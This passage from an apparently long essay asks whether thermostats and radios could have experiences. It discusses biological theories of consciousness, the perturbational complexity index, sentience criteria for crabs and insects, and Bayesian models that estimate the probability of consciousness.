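Biological accounts start from the fact that everything known to have experiences is alive. Searle thought that brains cause consciousness much as stomachs cause digestion, and he often pointed out that a computer simulation of a fire burns nothing. That comparison is less useful against a thermostat, which actually controls a room's temperature rather than simulating that control. Searle has to rely instead on his claim that thermostats lack whatever causal powers brains have.

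Block is more specific about where those powers might be. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), he distinguishes the computations a brain performs from the biological mechanisms that carry them out, such as electrochemical signalling in neurons. Experience may require the mechanisms. He points out that sophisticated machines look more likely than simple animals to be conscious if computations matter most, but less likely if mechanisms do. A thermostat is a poor candidate by either standard. The roundworm that seeks a familiar temperature has neurons that signal chemically, so it is a better candidate than any machine if mechanisms matter most.

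Block argues that most theories ignore the possibility that some mechanism is essential, though he doesn't claim to know which one, or that any is. The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives a positive reason to think that biology matters. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), he argues that experience probably depends on being a living thing that has to keep itself alive. On his view, the brain's most basic job is to predict and regulate the state of the body, including its temperature, blood pressure and energy supply. Emotions and moods are how this regulation feels, and perception of the outside world developed from the same process. He also thinks that the connection with life goes down to single cells, which continually rebuild themselves and their own boundaries.

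A thermostat also regulates temperature, but the room's rather than its own. If the heating fails and the room drops to 5°C, the thermostat works as well as before. A person's control system, by contrast, depends on the temperature it controls. Neurons at the base of the brain help keep the body close to 37°C. If the body cools to 28°C, the person is usually unconscious and may die, in which case those neurons die too.

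Self-maintenance also requires an organism to make its own parts. A bacterium uses energy from its food to build the enzymes that build its membrane, and the membrane keeps those enzymes from drifting away. A thermostat doesn't make any of its parts. If its electronics would fail in a hard frost, it would keep itself working by heating the room. That would give it a small stake in the result, but it still couldn't replace a worn contact. The homeostat, which the psychiatrist Ross Ashby built in 1948, is a harder case. It had four connected units, and when a unit's needle swung out of range, the machine changed its own connections until the needles settled. It regulated its own internal states, but nothing in it decayed if regulation failed.

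If life is necessary for experience, neither the thermostat nor the radio has any. But life isn't sufficient, since people under general anaesthesia are alive and their cells keep rebuilding themselves. Seth doesn't think every living thing is conscious, so his account needs a further condition to distinguish a person from a bacterium. Someone who favours executive function or flexible choice can say that this further condition explains consciousness by itself.

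Medical devices also make it harder to say which kind of self-maintenance matters. Dialysis machines clean patients' blood and artificial hearts pump it, yet nobody thinks these patients feel less. Seth can answer that their neurons are still alive. That answer narrows the requirement from the whole body to the brain's cells, and raises the question of what would happen to experience if those cells were replaced too.

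### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers used a thought experiment to argue that living material makes no difference to experience. In it, surgeons replace all of a person's neurons, one at a time, with chips that send the same signals the neurons would in every situation, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the final silicon brain has no experience, then experience must have disappeared during the replacement.

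Chalmers concludes that the silicon brain would have the same experiences as the original. If it had none, experience must have either vanished when the surgeons replaced a single neuron or faded gradually. He finds a sudden disappearance hard to believe. If experience faded, a person watching a football match halfway through the replacement would have only dim, washed-out experiences but would sincerely describe bright red shirts. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone whose reasoning was sound could be so wrong about their own experience.

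Searle thought that fading was quite possible. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he imagined a patient who feels himself going blind and wants to tell the doctors, but hears his own voice say that he can see perfectly well. In Chalmers's case, the chips are supposed to change only what the brain is made of. If Searle's patient thinks that he is going blind, something else in his brain has changed too.

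Seth doubts that the chips could exist, because neurons do more than pass on signals. Some seem to fire partly to clear away waste products of their own metabolism, so a perfect substitute would need to have waste to clear. A chip becomes more like a living cell as it copies more of a neuron's chemistry. McFadden could add that the chips would have to produce and respond to the same fields, or the person's behaviour would change. The replacement may therefore be impossible in practice. Chalmers's argument requires only that it make sense in principle, but a case so far from anything people have observed is a weak test of what would happen to experience.

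According to integrated information theory, chips that replaced neurons and were connected in the same pattern could keep the same Φ. A single computer that calculated what all the neurons would do might have almost none, even if it controlled the body just as well.

None of this makes it more likely that a thermostat is conscious. Chalmers's argument concerns a silicon system with the organisation of a whole human brain, and a thermostat has nothing like that organisation. Functional and biological accounts disagree sharply about whether the silicon system would be conscious, but both can accept that a thermostat is not.

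| Theory | Thermostat | Car radio | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Possibly a minimal experience | None as a whole, possibly a minimal one in the gain-control circuit | Whether the parts affect each other in both directions |
| McFadden's field theory | Not conscious | Not conscious, though he is unclear about whether broadcasts have "awareness" | Neither device produces complex thoughts of its own |
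| Pockett's field theory | None | None | Neither has a field with the required pattern in space |
| Biological accounts | None | None | Neither is alive or has the mechanisms of a brain |

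## Tests that might separate a radio from an animal brain

Doctors who examine unresponsive patients and biologists who study crabs have to make judgements before theorists agree, so they look for markers, which are behaviours or brain responses that count as evidence of experience. The most obvious candidates don't separate a radio from a human brain. Both are electrically active, both can produce complicated speech, and both can respond to changes around them, which for a radio means changes in the signal at its aerial.

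Signs like these are useful in people because the examiner already knows that the patient has a human brain and only wants to know what state it is in. Even in people, they can miss experience when the response is too demanding. Scientific American's *How to Detect Consciousness in People, Animals and Maybe Even AI* describes a test that the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues gave in 2005 to a woman who had been unresponsive for five months after a car accident. They asked her to imagine playing tennis, and areas of her brain linked to movement became active. A 2024 study found similar signs in about a quarter of unresponsive patients, but only 38% of visibly aware patients passed, probably because the test requires several minutes of concentration. The test relies on executive function to detect experience, so it misses conscious people who lack enough executive function to complete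 it. A radio would also fail, but that alone wouldn't show that it has no experiences.

### Taking a known device apart

Another approach is to look inside. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined his colleagues doing this to an old transistor radio that his wife had brought from Russia. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), they buy a large supply of identical radios, sort the hundred or so components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. A lucky researcher finds a wire without which the music stops. The wire leads to a long metal rod, which becomes the Most Important Component. Then a student finds a graphite object that some radios need when they don't need the rod, and the two camps argue until somebody discovers the switch that determines which one matters. (The rod and the graphite object are presumably aerials for different wavebands.)

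This method can identify a burnt-out part, but it does badly if several adjustable parts are slightly out of tune, because neither their appearance nor their connections reveal the fault. An engineer could fix either problem, which Lazebnik attributed to engineers' precise, quantitative language for describing circuits.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console. The simulation gave the state of all 3,510 of the chip's transistors at every moment, a level of detail nobody can get from a human brain. The chip ran the start of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

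Removing a single transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Some other removals stopped only one game, because that game happened to need the small, general job the transistor did, such as part of an addition. A careless researcher might have concluded that one of these transistors was specific to Donkey Kong. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity across regions of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the calculations. The methods found some real features, such as the clock signal that paces the chip, but the results fell far short of the explanation of a processor that engineering students learn.

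Neither Lazebnik nor Jonas and Kording were looking for experience, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalising freely from chips to brains. Still, if brain-like rhythms can arise as a by-product in a games console, finding them in an animal is weak evidence that it feels anything. Even in people, according to *Thermodynamics of consciousness*, brain rhythms and overall electrical activation have not consistently separated minimally conscious patients from unresponsive ones.

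### Stimulate, average and compress

A more successful test disturbs the brain and measures the complexity of its response. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) called this measure the perturbational complexity index (PCI) in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. Tononi was a coauthor, and the idea is close to integrated information theory. If the parts of a conscious brain work together while doing different things, a jolt to one part should produce a widespread, varied response.

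The procedure has five steps:

1. A magnetic coil beside the head delivers a brief pulse that activates a patch of cortex. The researchers repeat this some 200 times while 60 electrodes record the response.
2. They line up the recordings by the moment of the pulse and average them.
3. They estimate which parts of the cortex produced the averaged signal. For each place and moment in the first 300 milliseconds, they write 1 if the pulse caused significant activity and 0 if it didn't.
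4. They compress this grid of ones and zeros with a method called Lempel–Ziv, which gives a higher number if the grid contains more distinct patterns.
5. They adjust the number for the proportion of ones and zeros, so that a response doesn't score highly just because it is large.

One volunteer scored 0.51 while awake. During deep sleep, the same pulse caused only a brief local response, which scored 0.21. A stronger pulse during sleep set off a wave across much of the cortex, but the areas all responded in much the same way, and the score was still only 0.23.

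| State | Range of PCI |
|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 0.44–0.67 |
| Non-REM sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deep sedation or anaesthesia, with three drugs | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware but almost completely paralysed) | 0.51–0.62 |
| Minimally conscious state | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative state | 0.19–0.31 |

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, then tested 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious cases without error. The conscious cases included people dreaming or under the anaesthetic ketamine, who couldn't respond at the time but later described experiences. So the score doesn't depend on responsiveness, or on the sort of executive control that dreamers mostly lack.

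They chose the threshold to fit those 150 people, so its performance on other patients is a better test. It identified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues used the same threshold in Moscow and identified 11 of 12 (*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, 2020).

Results from patients in a vegetative state are harder to interpret. Nine of 43 scored above the threshold in the first study, as did four of 11 in Moscow. These scores might be errors, or the patients might have experiences that they can't express. Six months later, one of the four Moscow patients had become minimally conscious, two hadn't changed, and the group had no news of the fourth.

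All of this validation rests on what people report. The "unconscious" cases among the 150 were people who woke up and said they had experienced nothing. If they had experiences that left no memory, a low score does not rule out experience.

### Radio static

Suppose somebody tunes a radio between stations, so it produces only static. They then take readings of the voltage in its loudspeaker circuit, recording 1 when it is above zero and 0 when it is below. Sixteen readings of static might be 1011000101110010, while a steady whistle might give 1010101010101010.

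The compression method reads from left to right and ends each piece as soon as it forms a sequence that hasn't occurred before. It divides the static into seven pieces (1, 0, 11, 00, 010, 111 and a leftover 0010) but the whistle into only three (1, 0 and all the rest). By this measure static is more complex than a whistle, and a long stretch of static is about as hard to compress as possible. A test that only compressed a system's output would therefore give a badly tuned radio a very high score.

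PCI avoids this mistake by averaging first. The made-up readings below come from the same moment after each of four pulses. In the last column, each pulse also causes a 3-millivolt response.

| Pulse | Static alone | Static plus a repeatable response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 mV | +11 mV |
| 2 | −11 mV | −8 mV |
| 3 | +6 mV | +9 mV |
| 4 | −5 mV | −2 mV |
| Average | −0.5 mV | +2.5 mV |

The static mostly cancels out because it is unrelated to the pulse, while the response remains because it is the same each time. The static shrinks by a factor of the square root of the number of pulses. If it typically swings by 10 millivolts, then after 150 pulses about 10 ÷ √150 = 0.8 millivolts of it is left, compared with a response of 3 millivolts.

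With static alone, nothing after the pulse stands out from what came before it, so the grid is almost all zeros. Sinitsyn and colleagues set PCI to zero in such cases, so a score of zero means that the pulse had no detectable effect. Patients can also score zero, as 13 of the 43 vegetative patients in the earlier study did.

### What a radio's score would mean

A magnetic pulse would induce currents in the radio's coils and wiring, and the loudspeaker would probably click in the same way each time. The click would remain after averaging, but a single click that fades at the same rate everywhere is easy to compress, so an ordinary radio would probably get a low score.

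Comparing that score with 0.31 would be a mistake, because 0.31 applies to human brains tested with one particular procedure. Somebody testing a radio would have to decide where to attach the probes, how strong to make the pulse and how long to record. Three hundred milliseconds suits the cortex, but much of a radio's circuitry responds within millionths of a second. Different choices could give very different scores, and no radio is known to be conscious, so there is nothing to check them against. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (2025) warns that even the versions of PCI for other kinds of brain recording can't be used to infer consciousness directly.

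A high score would be no more informative. Imagine a box with 60 lights, each of which plays back its own stored random sequence of ons and offs whenever the box detects a pulse. At one step per millisecond, storing 300 milliseconds of this takes 18,000 bits, a little over two kilobytes. The display is the same every time, so it survives averaging, and it is random, so it hardly compresses. The box could score higher than any person, yet its lights don't affect one another. Researchers can assume that a varied and widespread response in a brain comes from interaction between areas, because they know roughly how the cortex works, but that assumption is false for the box.

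PCI transfers to some animals. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* reports that the score also falls sharply in rats when they go from wakefulness to anaesthesia. Rats have a cortex, and researchers can compare the same rat in both states. A radio has no known equivalent of anaesthesia, and switching it off stops all its functions at once.

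Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, tried a similar score on small artificial agents, some of which had a global workspace with four memory slots. If the score tracked integration in every system, adding the workspace should have raised it. Instead, the workspace lowered the score, possibly because forcing everything through one shared store made the agents' activity more repetitive. Phua denies that any of the agents are conscious, so the result is evidence only against applying the score to engineered systems.

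### Trade-offs, memory and wounds

Biologists who study pain in crabs and insects rely mostly on behaviour. *Shock avoidance by discrimination learning* points out that nerve activity in response to damage doesn't show that an animal has an unpleasant experience. Reflexes don't show this either. A person pulls a hand away from a hot pan before feeling any pain, and the amplifier chips in many car radios shut themselves down when they overheat.

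Biologists therefore look for responses to injury that depend on what else the animal stands to lose. In *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, Elwood and Appel (2009) gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside the empty snail shells they live in. Only shocked crabs abandoned their shells, and fewer did so if the shell came from a snail species that hermit crabs prefer. Most of the shocked crabs stayed in their shells. When offered a new shell, these crabs were more likely to move in than crabs that had received no shock. They also approached the new shell faster and spent less time inspecting it. In *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs*, Magee and Elwood (2016) found that shocked crabs were more reluctant to leave their shells when the water smelled of a predator.

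The crabs weighed the shock against the value of the shell, which rules out a simple reflex and is a good example of flexible choice among competing needs. It is weaker evidence of pain, because this weighing might take no more than adding up a few signals. The heating controller with a battery gauge does something similar for warmth and power. The crabs' later haste to change shells shows that the shock had a lasting effect, but a thermostat's single bit of memory could also produce one on a smaller scale.

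Trace conditioning is more directly connected with experience in people. In this kind of learning, a signal such as a tone ends and, perhaps a second later, something else happens, such as a puff of air to the eye. Clark and Squire reported in 1998 that people learned to blink in time for the puff only if they had noticed that the tone predicted it. When the tone and the puff overlapped, people learned whether or not they had noticed. Later researchers have disputed how sharp this difference is.

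In reversal learning, the animal first learns that one of two options brings a reward, and then the experimenter switches the reward to the other. Travers, Frith and Shea found in 2018 that hidden cues could influence how fast people responded, but that people adapted to a reversal only when they were aware of the cues. Reversal learning also resembles the card-sorting test that patients with frontal damage find hard.

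Wound tending is another marker. Susan Blackmore's *Are Humans the Only Conscious Animal?*, in Scientific American, describes injured prawns that limp and rub their wounds, and do so less after receiving painkillers. However, a local anaesthetic might just stop the signal from the wound, whether or not the animal would have felt it. An animal that goes out of its way to get the drug provides stronger evidence. In one experiment, octopuses avoided a chamber they had previously preferred after they came to associate it with a painful injury. They then came to prefer the chamber where experimenters had relieved their pain.

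### Eight criteria for crabs and octopuses

The philosopher Jonathan Birch led a review of such evidence for the British government, *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021). The reviewers drew on more than 300 studies and rated their confidence that each group of animals met eight criteria. The hermit crabs belong to the group in the last column.

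| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Hermit crabs and relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve cells that detect harmful stimuli | Very high | High | High |
| Brain regions that combine information | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| Connections between the two | High | Low | Low |
| Painkillers or anaesthetics change responses to harm | High | Very high | Low |
| Trade-offs between threat and reward | Medium | Low | Medium |
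| Flexible self-protection, such as tending wounds | Very high | Very high | High |
| Learning by association | Very high | High | Low |
| Behaviour showing that an injured animal values painkillers | High | Very low | Very low |

In the reviewers' scheme, high or very high confidence that an animal meets at least seven criteria counts as very strong evidence of sentience, the capacity to have feelings. Five criteria count as strong evidence and three as substantial evidence. Octopuses meet seven, true crabs five, and hermit crabs and their relatives three. Despite Elwood's experiments, the reviewers had only medium confidence that hermit crabs make trade-offs.

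A low rating means that the evidence is thin, not that the animal failed the criterion. The reviewers were never highly confident that a group failed a criterion, but they had picked these animals as plausible candidates. They recommended that British welfare law treat all these animals as sentient, and Parliament extended protection to them in 2022.

No criterion is meant to be conclusive by itself. Nicola Clayton, who wrote the foreword, asked whether some criteria, such as the two about painkillers, tend to occur together. If they do, meeting both is weaker evidence than meeting two unrelated criteria. The thresholds of three, five and seven are a convention, and meeting seven criteria doesn't correspond to any particular probability of feeling pain.

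### Insects and the brain features that mammals share

Insects have done better on these criteria than most people would have expected. Gibbons and colleagues (2022) let bumblebees choose between unheated feeders and feeders heated to a harmful 55°C. The bees avoided the heated feeders when both kinds were equally sweet, but used the heated ones more as the unheated ones became less sweet. They chose by colours they had learned to associate with the feeders, so the trade-off happened in the brain and not only in the nerves that sense heat. In 2024 the same group reported that bees groomed an antenna more after a hot probe touched it.

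Bees also cope with reversals. When Strang and Sherry (2014) swapped the rewarded colour nine times, bumblebees made fewer errors as the swaps went on. Fruit flies can learn through trace conditioning, in which a gap in time separates the two stimuli. Grover and colleagues (2022) found that distracting a fly during the gap disrupted the brain activity that bridges it.

A 2022 review of insects by Gibbons, Crump and colleagues used the same eight criteria and found strong evidence of pain in adult flies and cockroaches, and substantial evidence in adults of three other orders, including bees. But Eisemann and colleagues noted in 1984 that insects walk on crushed legs without limping, and that a locust may keep feeding while a mantis eats it. Insects may feel some injuries and not others, or the grooming and the trade-offs may involve no feeling.

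Someone who starts from anatomy instead will find insects harder to include. Baars listed the features of waking human brains that all mammals share in *On the difficulty of distinguishing between conscious brain functions* (2000):

- Electrical activity that is fast, irregular and low in voltage during waking, and slow, regular and high in voltage during deep sleep.
- A region of the brainstem called the reticular formation, where damage of less than a cubic centimetre can abolish the waking state.
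- Small clusters of cells in the thalamus, the intralaminar nuclei, where even smaller cuts on both sides have the same effect.
- Brainstem cells that release chemicals throughout the forebrain and control waking, sleeping and dreaming.

Surgeons can remove an entire hemisphere of the cortex without causing a coma. Baars concluded that people who infer experience in one another from behaviour and brain activity should do the same for other mammals, and that sceptics have the burden of proof. His case is strong because the features he cites occur together and have the same effects in every mammal studied. Any one of them is much weaker evidence alone, since radio static is also fast, irregular and low in voltage.

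Insects have neither a cortex nor a thalamus. Barron and Klein argued in 2016 that insects don't need them for experience, because structures in the middle of the insect brain combine information in the same way that Merker says the upper brainstem does in vertebrates. They excluded the roundworm *C. elegans*, partly because it searches at random when hungry. Their argument depends on Merker's disputed claim that such a system is enough for experience. The biologist Brian Key thinks even fish lack the circuits necessary for experience. Dozens of scientists signed a 2024 declaration that there is at least a realistic possibility of consciousness in many invertebrates, including insects.

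Researchers compiled Baars's list by studying mammals, so it can't show whether other animals produce experience by different means. If we treated its items as necessary conditions, we would exclude insects, octopuses and radios alike.

### Whether the tests work outside the animal kingdom

The evidence for all these markers comes from humans, so applying them to other systems raises the same problem as applying theories of consciousness to those systems. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* points out that nearly all of those theories rest on data from adults who can report their experiences.

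Shared ancestry makes it safer to extend the markers to animals. If a rat's brain inherited the same structures as a human brain, and anaesthetics affect both in the same way, the simplest explanation is that similar causes are at work. The inference is weaker for bees, because their last common ancestor with people lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system at most. Radios share no ancestry with people, so the inference doesn't apply to them.

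A designer can also build a device to pass a particular test. As Blackmore notes, it would be easy to put pressure sensors in a robotic cat's tail and make the cat screech when somebody steps on it. The screech would not be evidence of pain, because the cat would screech whether or not it felt anything. The learning tests are not much harder to pass. A capacitor that holds its charge for a second can bridge the gap in trace conditioning. A device with one bit of memory can handle reversals by sticking with one option until it fails and then switching to the other. If the reward is completely reliable, the device makes one error per reversal, which is fewer than a bee makes.

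One reply is to look for clusters of markers. Birch suggested in 2020 that conscious perception makes a group of abilities easier, including trace conditioning, rapid reversal learning and linking information from different senses. Researchers could test this in bees by masking a stimulus, as they do with people. If masking removed all these abilities together but left simpler learning intact, that would suggest a single underlying difference like the one between seen and unseen stimuli in people. A box with a capacitor and a one-bit memory would not show this pattern, because its abilities are unrelated.

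Clusters make an accidental pass less likely, but they don't solve the problem by themselves, because an engineer who had read Birch's proposal could still build a device with the right pattern. A robotic cat's behaviour, unlike a bee's, is designed to impress people.

The philosophers Tim Bayne and Nicholas Shea have proposed extending tests for consciousness step by step. According to Scientific American, researchers would begin with healthy adults, keep the tests that work, and try them on a slightly different group, such as people under anaesthesia. Tests that agree with one another would gain credibility before researchers moved on to other groups and eventually to other kinds of system. The neuroscientist Christof Koch doubts that this can produce a general test without a widely accepted theory, and he thinks scientists can validate such a theory only in people. It is also unclear how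 to order the groups. Liad Mudrik, who is trying to make the proposal practical, says that researchers can't yet tell whether an AI system is closer to a conscious human than a budgie or a bee is. A radio would presumably come near the end of the order, far from any group in which the tests have been checked.

Knowing the mechanism is more useful for devices, because engineers have that knowledge. They can open the robotic cat and find a pressure switch wired to a recording, or open the box of lights and find 60 separate memories. They can also tell whether a device merely imitates a marker or contains the process that produces it in people. This difference matters because, if global availability is enough for experience, a device that has it is conscious even if somebody built it to pass a test.

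Fully explaining a system's behaviour by its mechanism doesn't rule out experience. A complete map of a hermit crab's nervous system might one day explain how the crab chooses a shell without any reference to experience. If a similar map of a human brain explained human behaviour, we would not conclude that people feel nothing.

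## Attempts to put a probability on experience in simple systems

No single theory or indicator settles whether a simple device has experiences, so some researchers combine many of them to calculate a probability that it does. They list indicators, such as having a model of oneself or consisting of carbon compounds. For each theory, they estimate how strongly each indicator counts for or against experience. They then average the results across theories, giving more weight to those that seem more plausible.

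### One update by hand

The calculation for each theory uses Bayes's theorem, a rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence. Imagine 6,000 systems, of which 1,000 have experiences. A system picked at random has a one-in-six chance of having them, which is the starting probability, or prior. The other numbers are invented too:

- All the systems with experiences respond to their surroundings, as do 90% of the rest.
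- 10% of the systems with experiences can't choose flexibly among needs, compared with 80% of the rest.
- 20% of the systems with experiences can't learn, compared with 80% of the rest.

Somebody now examines a basic thermostat and, after each finding, crosses out every system that differs from it.

| Finding | Systems left with experiences | Systems left without | Probability of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
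| None yet | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16.7% |
| It responds to its surroundings | 1,000 | 4,500 | 18.2% |
| It can't choose flexibly among needs | 100 | 3,600 | 2.7% |
| It can't learn | 20 | 2,880 | 0.7% |

The first finding makes little difference because nearly everything responds to its surroundings. The second matters most, because it is eight times as common among systems without experiences. This factor is called a likelihood ratio. Multiplying the starting odds by all three ratios gives the same answer as the table:

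1/5 × 10/9 × 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/144, or a probability of about 0.7%.

The percentages used in the arithmetic are uncertain, although the arithmetic itself is certain. For example, if many simple devices have experiences, a device's lack of flexible choice is only weak evidence that it has no experiences.

### Humans, chickens and a 1960s chatbot

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 "stances" on consciousness with 206 indicators. Most of the researchers work at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The stances include the workspace theory, integrated information theory and two versions of recurrent processing theory. Others are looser views, such as the view that a system is probably conscious if dealing with it feels like dealing with a person.

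The indicators are evidence for 20 broader features, such as selective attention, and under each stance some of these features count as evidence of consciousness. In the model, each feature has a rating for "support" (how much more common it is among conscious systems) and for "demandingness" (how rare it is among unconscious ones). A feature with the top rating on both multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 45 if present and about 0.1 if absent.

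Sixteen experts estimated how likely it was that language models from 2024 had each indicator, though only six covered the full list. Two experts did the same for chickens. Shiller and colleagues supplied their own answers for humans and ELIZA because they thought these would be uncontroversial. Another 13 experts rated how plausible each stance was. The prior for every system was one in six.

| System | Range across the 13 stances | Weighted total |
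|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.60–0.96 | 0.85 |
| Chickens | 0.20–0.82 | 0.49 |
| ELIZA | 0.03 or lower | 0.006 |

For scale, the language models scored 0.08. ELIZA was a chatbot from the 1960s that played a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and replying from a fixed script. It is the nearest case in the study to a thermostat or a radio, because it followed fixed rules and never learned. Its score implies that the evidence divided the odds of consciousness by about 33. (The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 0.05, which would divide them by only 20.)

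The model's probability of 0.85 that humans are conscious looks absurdly low. Shiller and colleagues explain that the model leaves out people's best evidence, their knowledge of their own experiences. It estimates how confident somebody should be that an unfamiliar species is conscious after learning only its indicators. They also say it would be a mistake to conclude that chickens have a 50% chance of being conscious. They put more trust in how the systems rank and in whether the evidence raised or lowered each probability.

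Nobody has published a score for a car radio, but one of the 13 stances could raise its score above ELIZA's. The "pure" version of recurrent processing theory treats feedback as overwhelming evidence of consciousness, whatever the feedback is for, and a radio's automatic gain control is a feedback loop. Suppose the radio scored 0.30 on this stance, half the human score. If the stances had equal weight, that would add 2.3 percentage points to the radio's total, almost four times ELIZA's total score. Shiller and colleagues could avoid this by requiring a richer kind of feedback, but they would have to decide how rich it must be.

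### A thermostat that scores zero

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories by the level of description at which, according to each theory, consciousness depends on a system's organisation. Workspace theory, for example, usually belongs at the computational level, and integrated information theory at the level of causal structure. The framework has five levels and 37 indicators.

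| Level | What it describes | Indicators | Present in a fly | Present in a thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | What the system does | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Computational | How it processes information | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Causal structure | How its physical parts affect one another | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Organismic | How it keeps itself going | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Organism and environment | How it deals with its surroundings through a body | 8 | 8 | 0 |

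The counts for the fly come from the paper's chart, although in the text the fly has only most of the eight indicators in the last row. Chandaria and colleagues grant the thermostat two indicators "with considerable charity", that it responds in proportion to what happens and that it regulates something. The second is especially generous, because a thermostat regulates the room, not itself.

The model calculates a probability for each level, then takes an average weighted by how likely each level is to be the one that matters.

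| Weight given to the levels | Human | Fly | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.000 | 0.913 | 0.000 |
| 40% each on the behavioural and computational levels | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.000 |
| 40% each on the organismic and environmental levels | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.000 |

The weights make no difference to the results for the human, which has every indicator, or the thermostat, which has almost none. The fly's probabilities are highest at the levels that describe it in the finest detail, and these raise its probabilities at the other levels. In the model, a system that has what consciousness requires at one level has an 80% chance of having it at the next, less detailed level, compared with 20% for a system that lacks it.

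Chandaria and colleagues say that they made up the pattern of indicators to show how the model behaves, so none of these figures, including the 0.913 for flies, is a measurement. They present the human and the thermostat as checks of "face validity", meaning that a sensible model should give the answers that nearly everyone expects. A result of 0.4 for the thermostat would have given them a reason to change the model.

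The thermostat's score therefore can't be independent evidence that thermostats have no experiences. If someone sets kitchen scales to read zero when the pan is empty, that reading doesn't prove the pan is empty. The same applies to ELIZA, since Shiller and colleagues say that its low score makes them more confident in their model. The two low scores don't confirm each other either, because Muñoz Morán worked on both models and the second takes its estimates of how informative each indicator is from the first.

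The result also depends on judgements that a defender of conscious thermostats would dispute. The indicators for causal structure include feedback and integration of information. A mechanical thermostat arguably has a little of both, because its coil and magnet affect each other, but Chandaria and colleagues count both as absent.

They also warn against treating an indicator as absent when the system cannot be tested for it. Such an indicator should leave the probability unchanged. Several of the behavioural indicators involve conversation, and the thermostat's assessment counts them all as absent, even though a thermostat has no means of conversing and so cannot be tested for them. Correcting this might not change the score much, because the indicator for having a self-model would still count as absent. Engineers can see from the wiring that a thermostat has no model of itself.

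### What the numbers leave out

Shiller and colleagues chose a prior of one in six partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see, and they don't claim that it is correct. In the calculation by hand, the same evidence would give the thermostat a 3.4% probability of being conscious with a prior of 50%, and about one in 29 million with a prior of one in a million. The prior is supposed to be the probability that an arbitrary system is conscious, but that depends on which systems are included. A group of animals and robots would justify a much higher prior than one that included every kettle and doorbell.

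Leaving out a theory can matter even more. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that their 13 stances don't include panpsychism. If they added a stance on which every device has experiences and gave it a weight of only 1%, ELIZA's total would rise from 0.6% to about 1.6%, and most of that would come from the stance with the smallest weight. Many panpsychists would reject this stance, but Chalmers's unrestricted principle about information would have much the same effect. Chandaria and colleagues treat panpsychism as a view about what consciousness is, a question they set aside, and divide all the weight among their five levels. When nearly every theory denies that a system has experiences, its total depends mostly on how much weight the remaining theories get.

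The models also treat indicators as more independent than they are. Shiller and colleagues illustrate the mistake with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. A device that has no model of itself can't monitor its own thinking either, so a model that gives full weight to both absences counts nearly the same fact twice.

Treating the indicators as independent could greatly affect the result for the thermostat, which lacks 35 of Chandaria's 37 indicators. As a simplified example, suppose each absence multiplies the odds by 0.7 and the prior is again one in six. Thirty-five independent absences would reduce the probability to less than one in a million. If the 35 absences reflected only five separate facts about the thermostat, the probability would be about 3%. Both models limit the double counting somewhat by grouping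 related indicators, but they still treat the indicators within each group as independent. A very low score is therefore better evidence that a system is less likely to be conscious than others are than of how unlikely it is to be conscious.

### Tiny probabilities and moral concern

The thermostat's 0.000 is rounded, so it means less than one in 2,000, not zero. Some philosophers think that people should take even very small chances of harm into account if enough individuals might be affected. Jeff Sebo discusses an extreme case in *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (2023). He argues that utilitarians, who hold that we should bring about as much welfare as possible, could have to prioritize huge populations of tiny animals, even if those animals have only a low chance of being sentient. He calls this "Pascal's bugging" and suggests that utilitarians should accept it in theory but might be able to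 avoid some of it in practice.

In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) apply this kind of estimate to the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects. If there is a 10% chance that each has a millionth of a person's sentience, insects' interests together outweigh those of all humanity by about a hundred to one.

Devices are numerous, but not nearly as numerous as insects. Suppose there are ten billion thermostats and radios, each with a one-in-a-million chance of having a millionth of a person's capacity for feeling. Their expected total is

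10,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01,

or a hundredth of one person. With a 10% chance each, the total would be equivalent to 1,000 people, which is still tiny beside humanity. The total would be much larger if the possible subjects were small circuits inside the devices. Ten billion devices with a billion such circuits each would contain as many candidates as there are insects.

The average also does not show that thermostats of the same design would presumably all have experiences or all lack them. A one-in-a-million chance for each thermostat is therefore a tiny chance of a very large number of subjects rather than a near certainty of a few. Someone who only multiplies the probability by the number of thermostats will treat these as equivalent, but many people would not.

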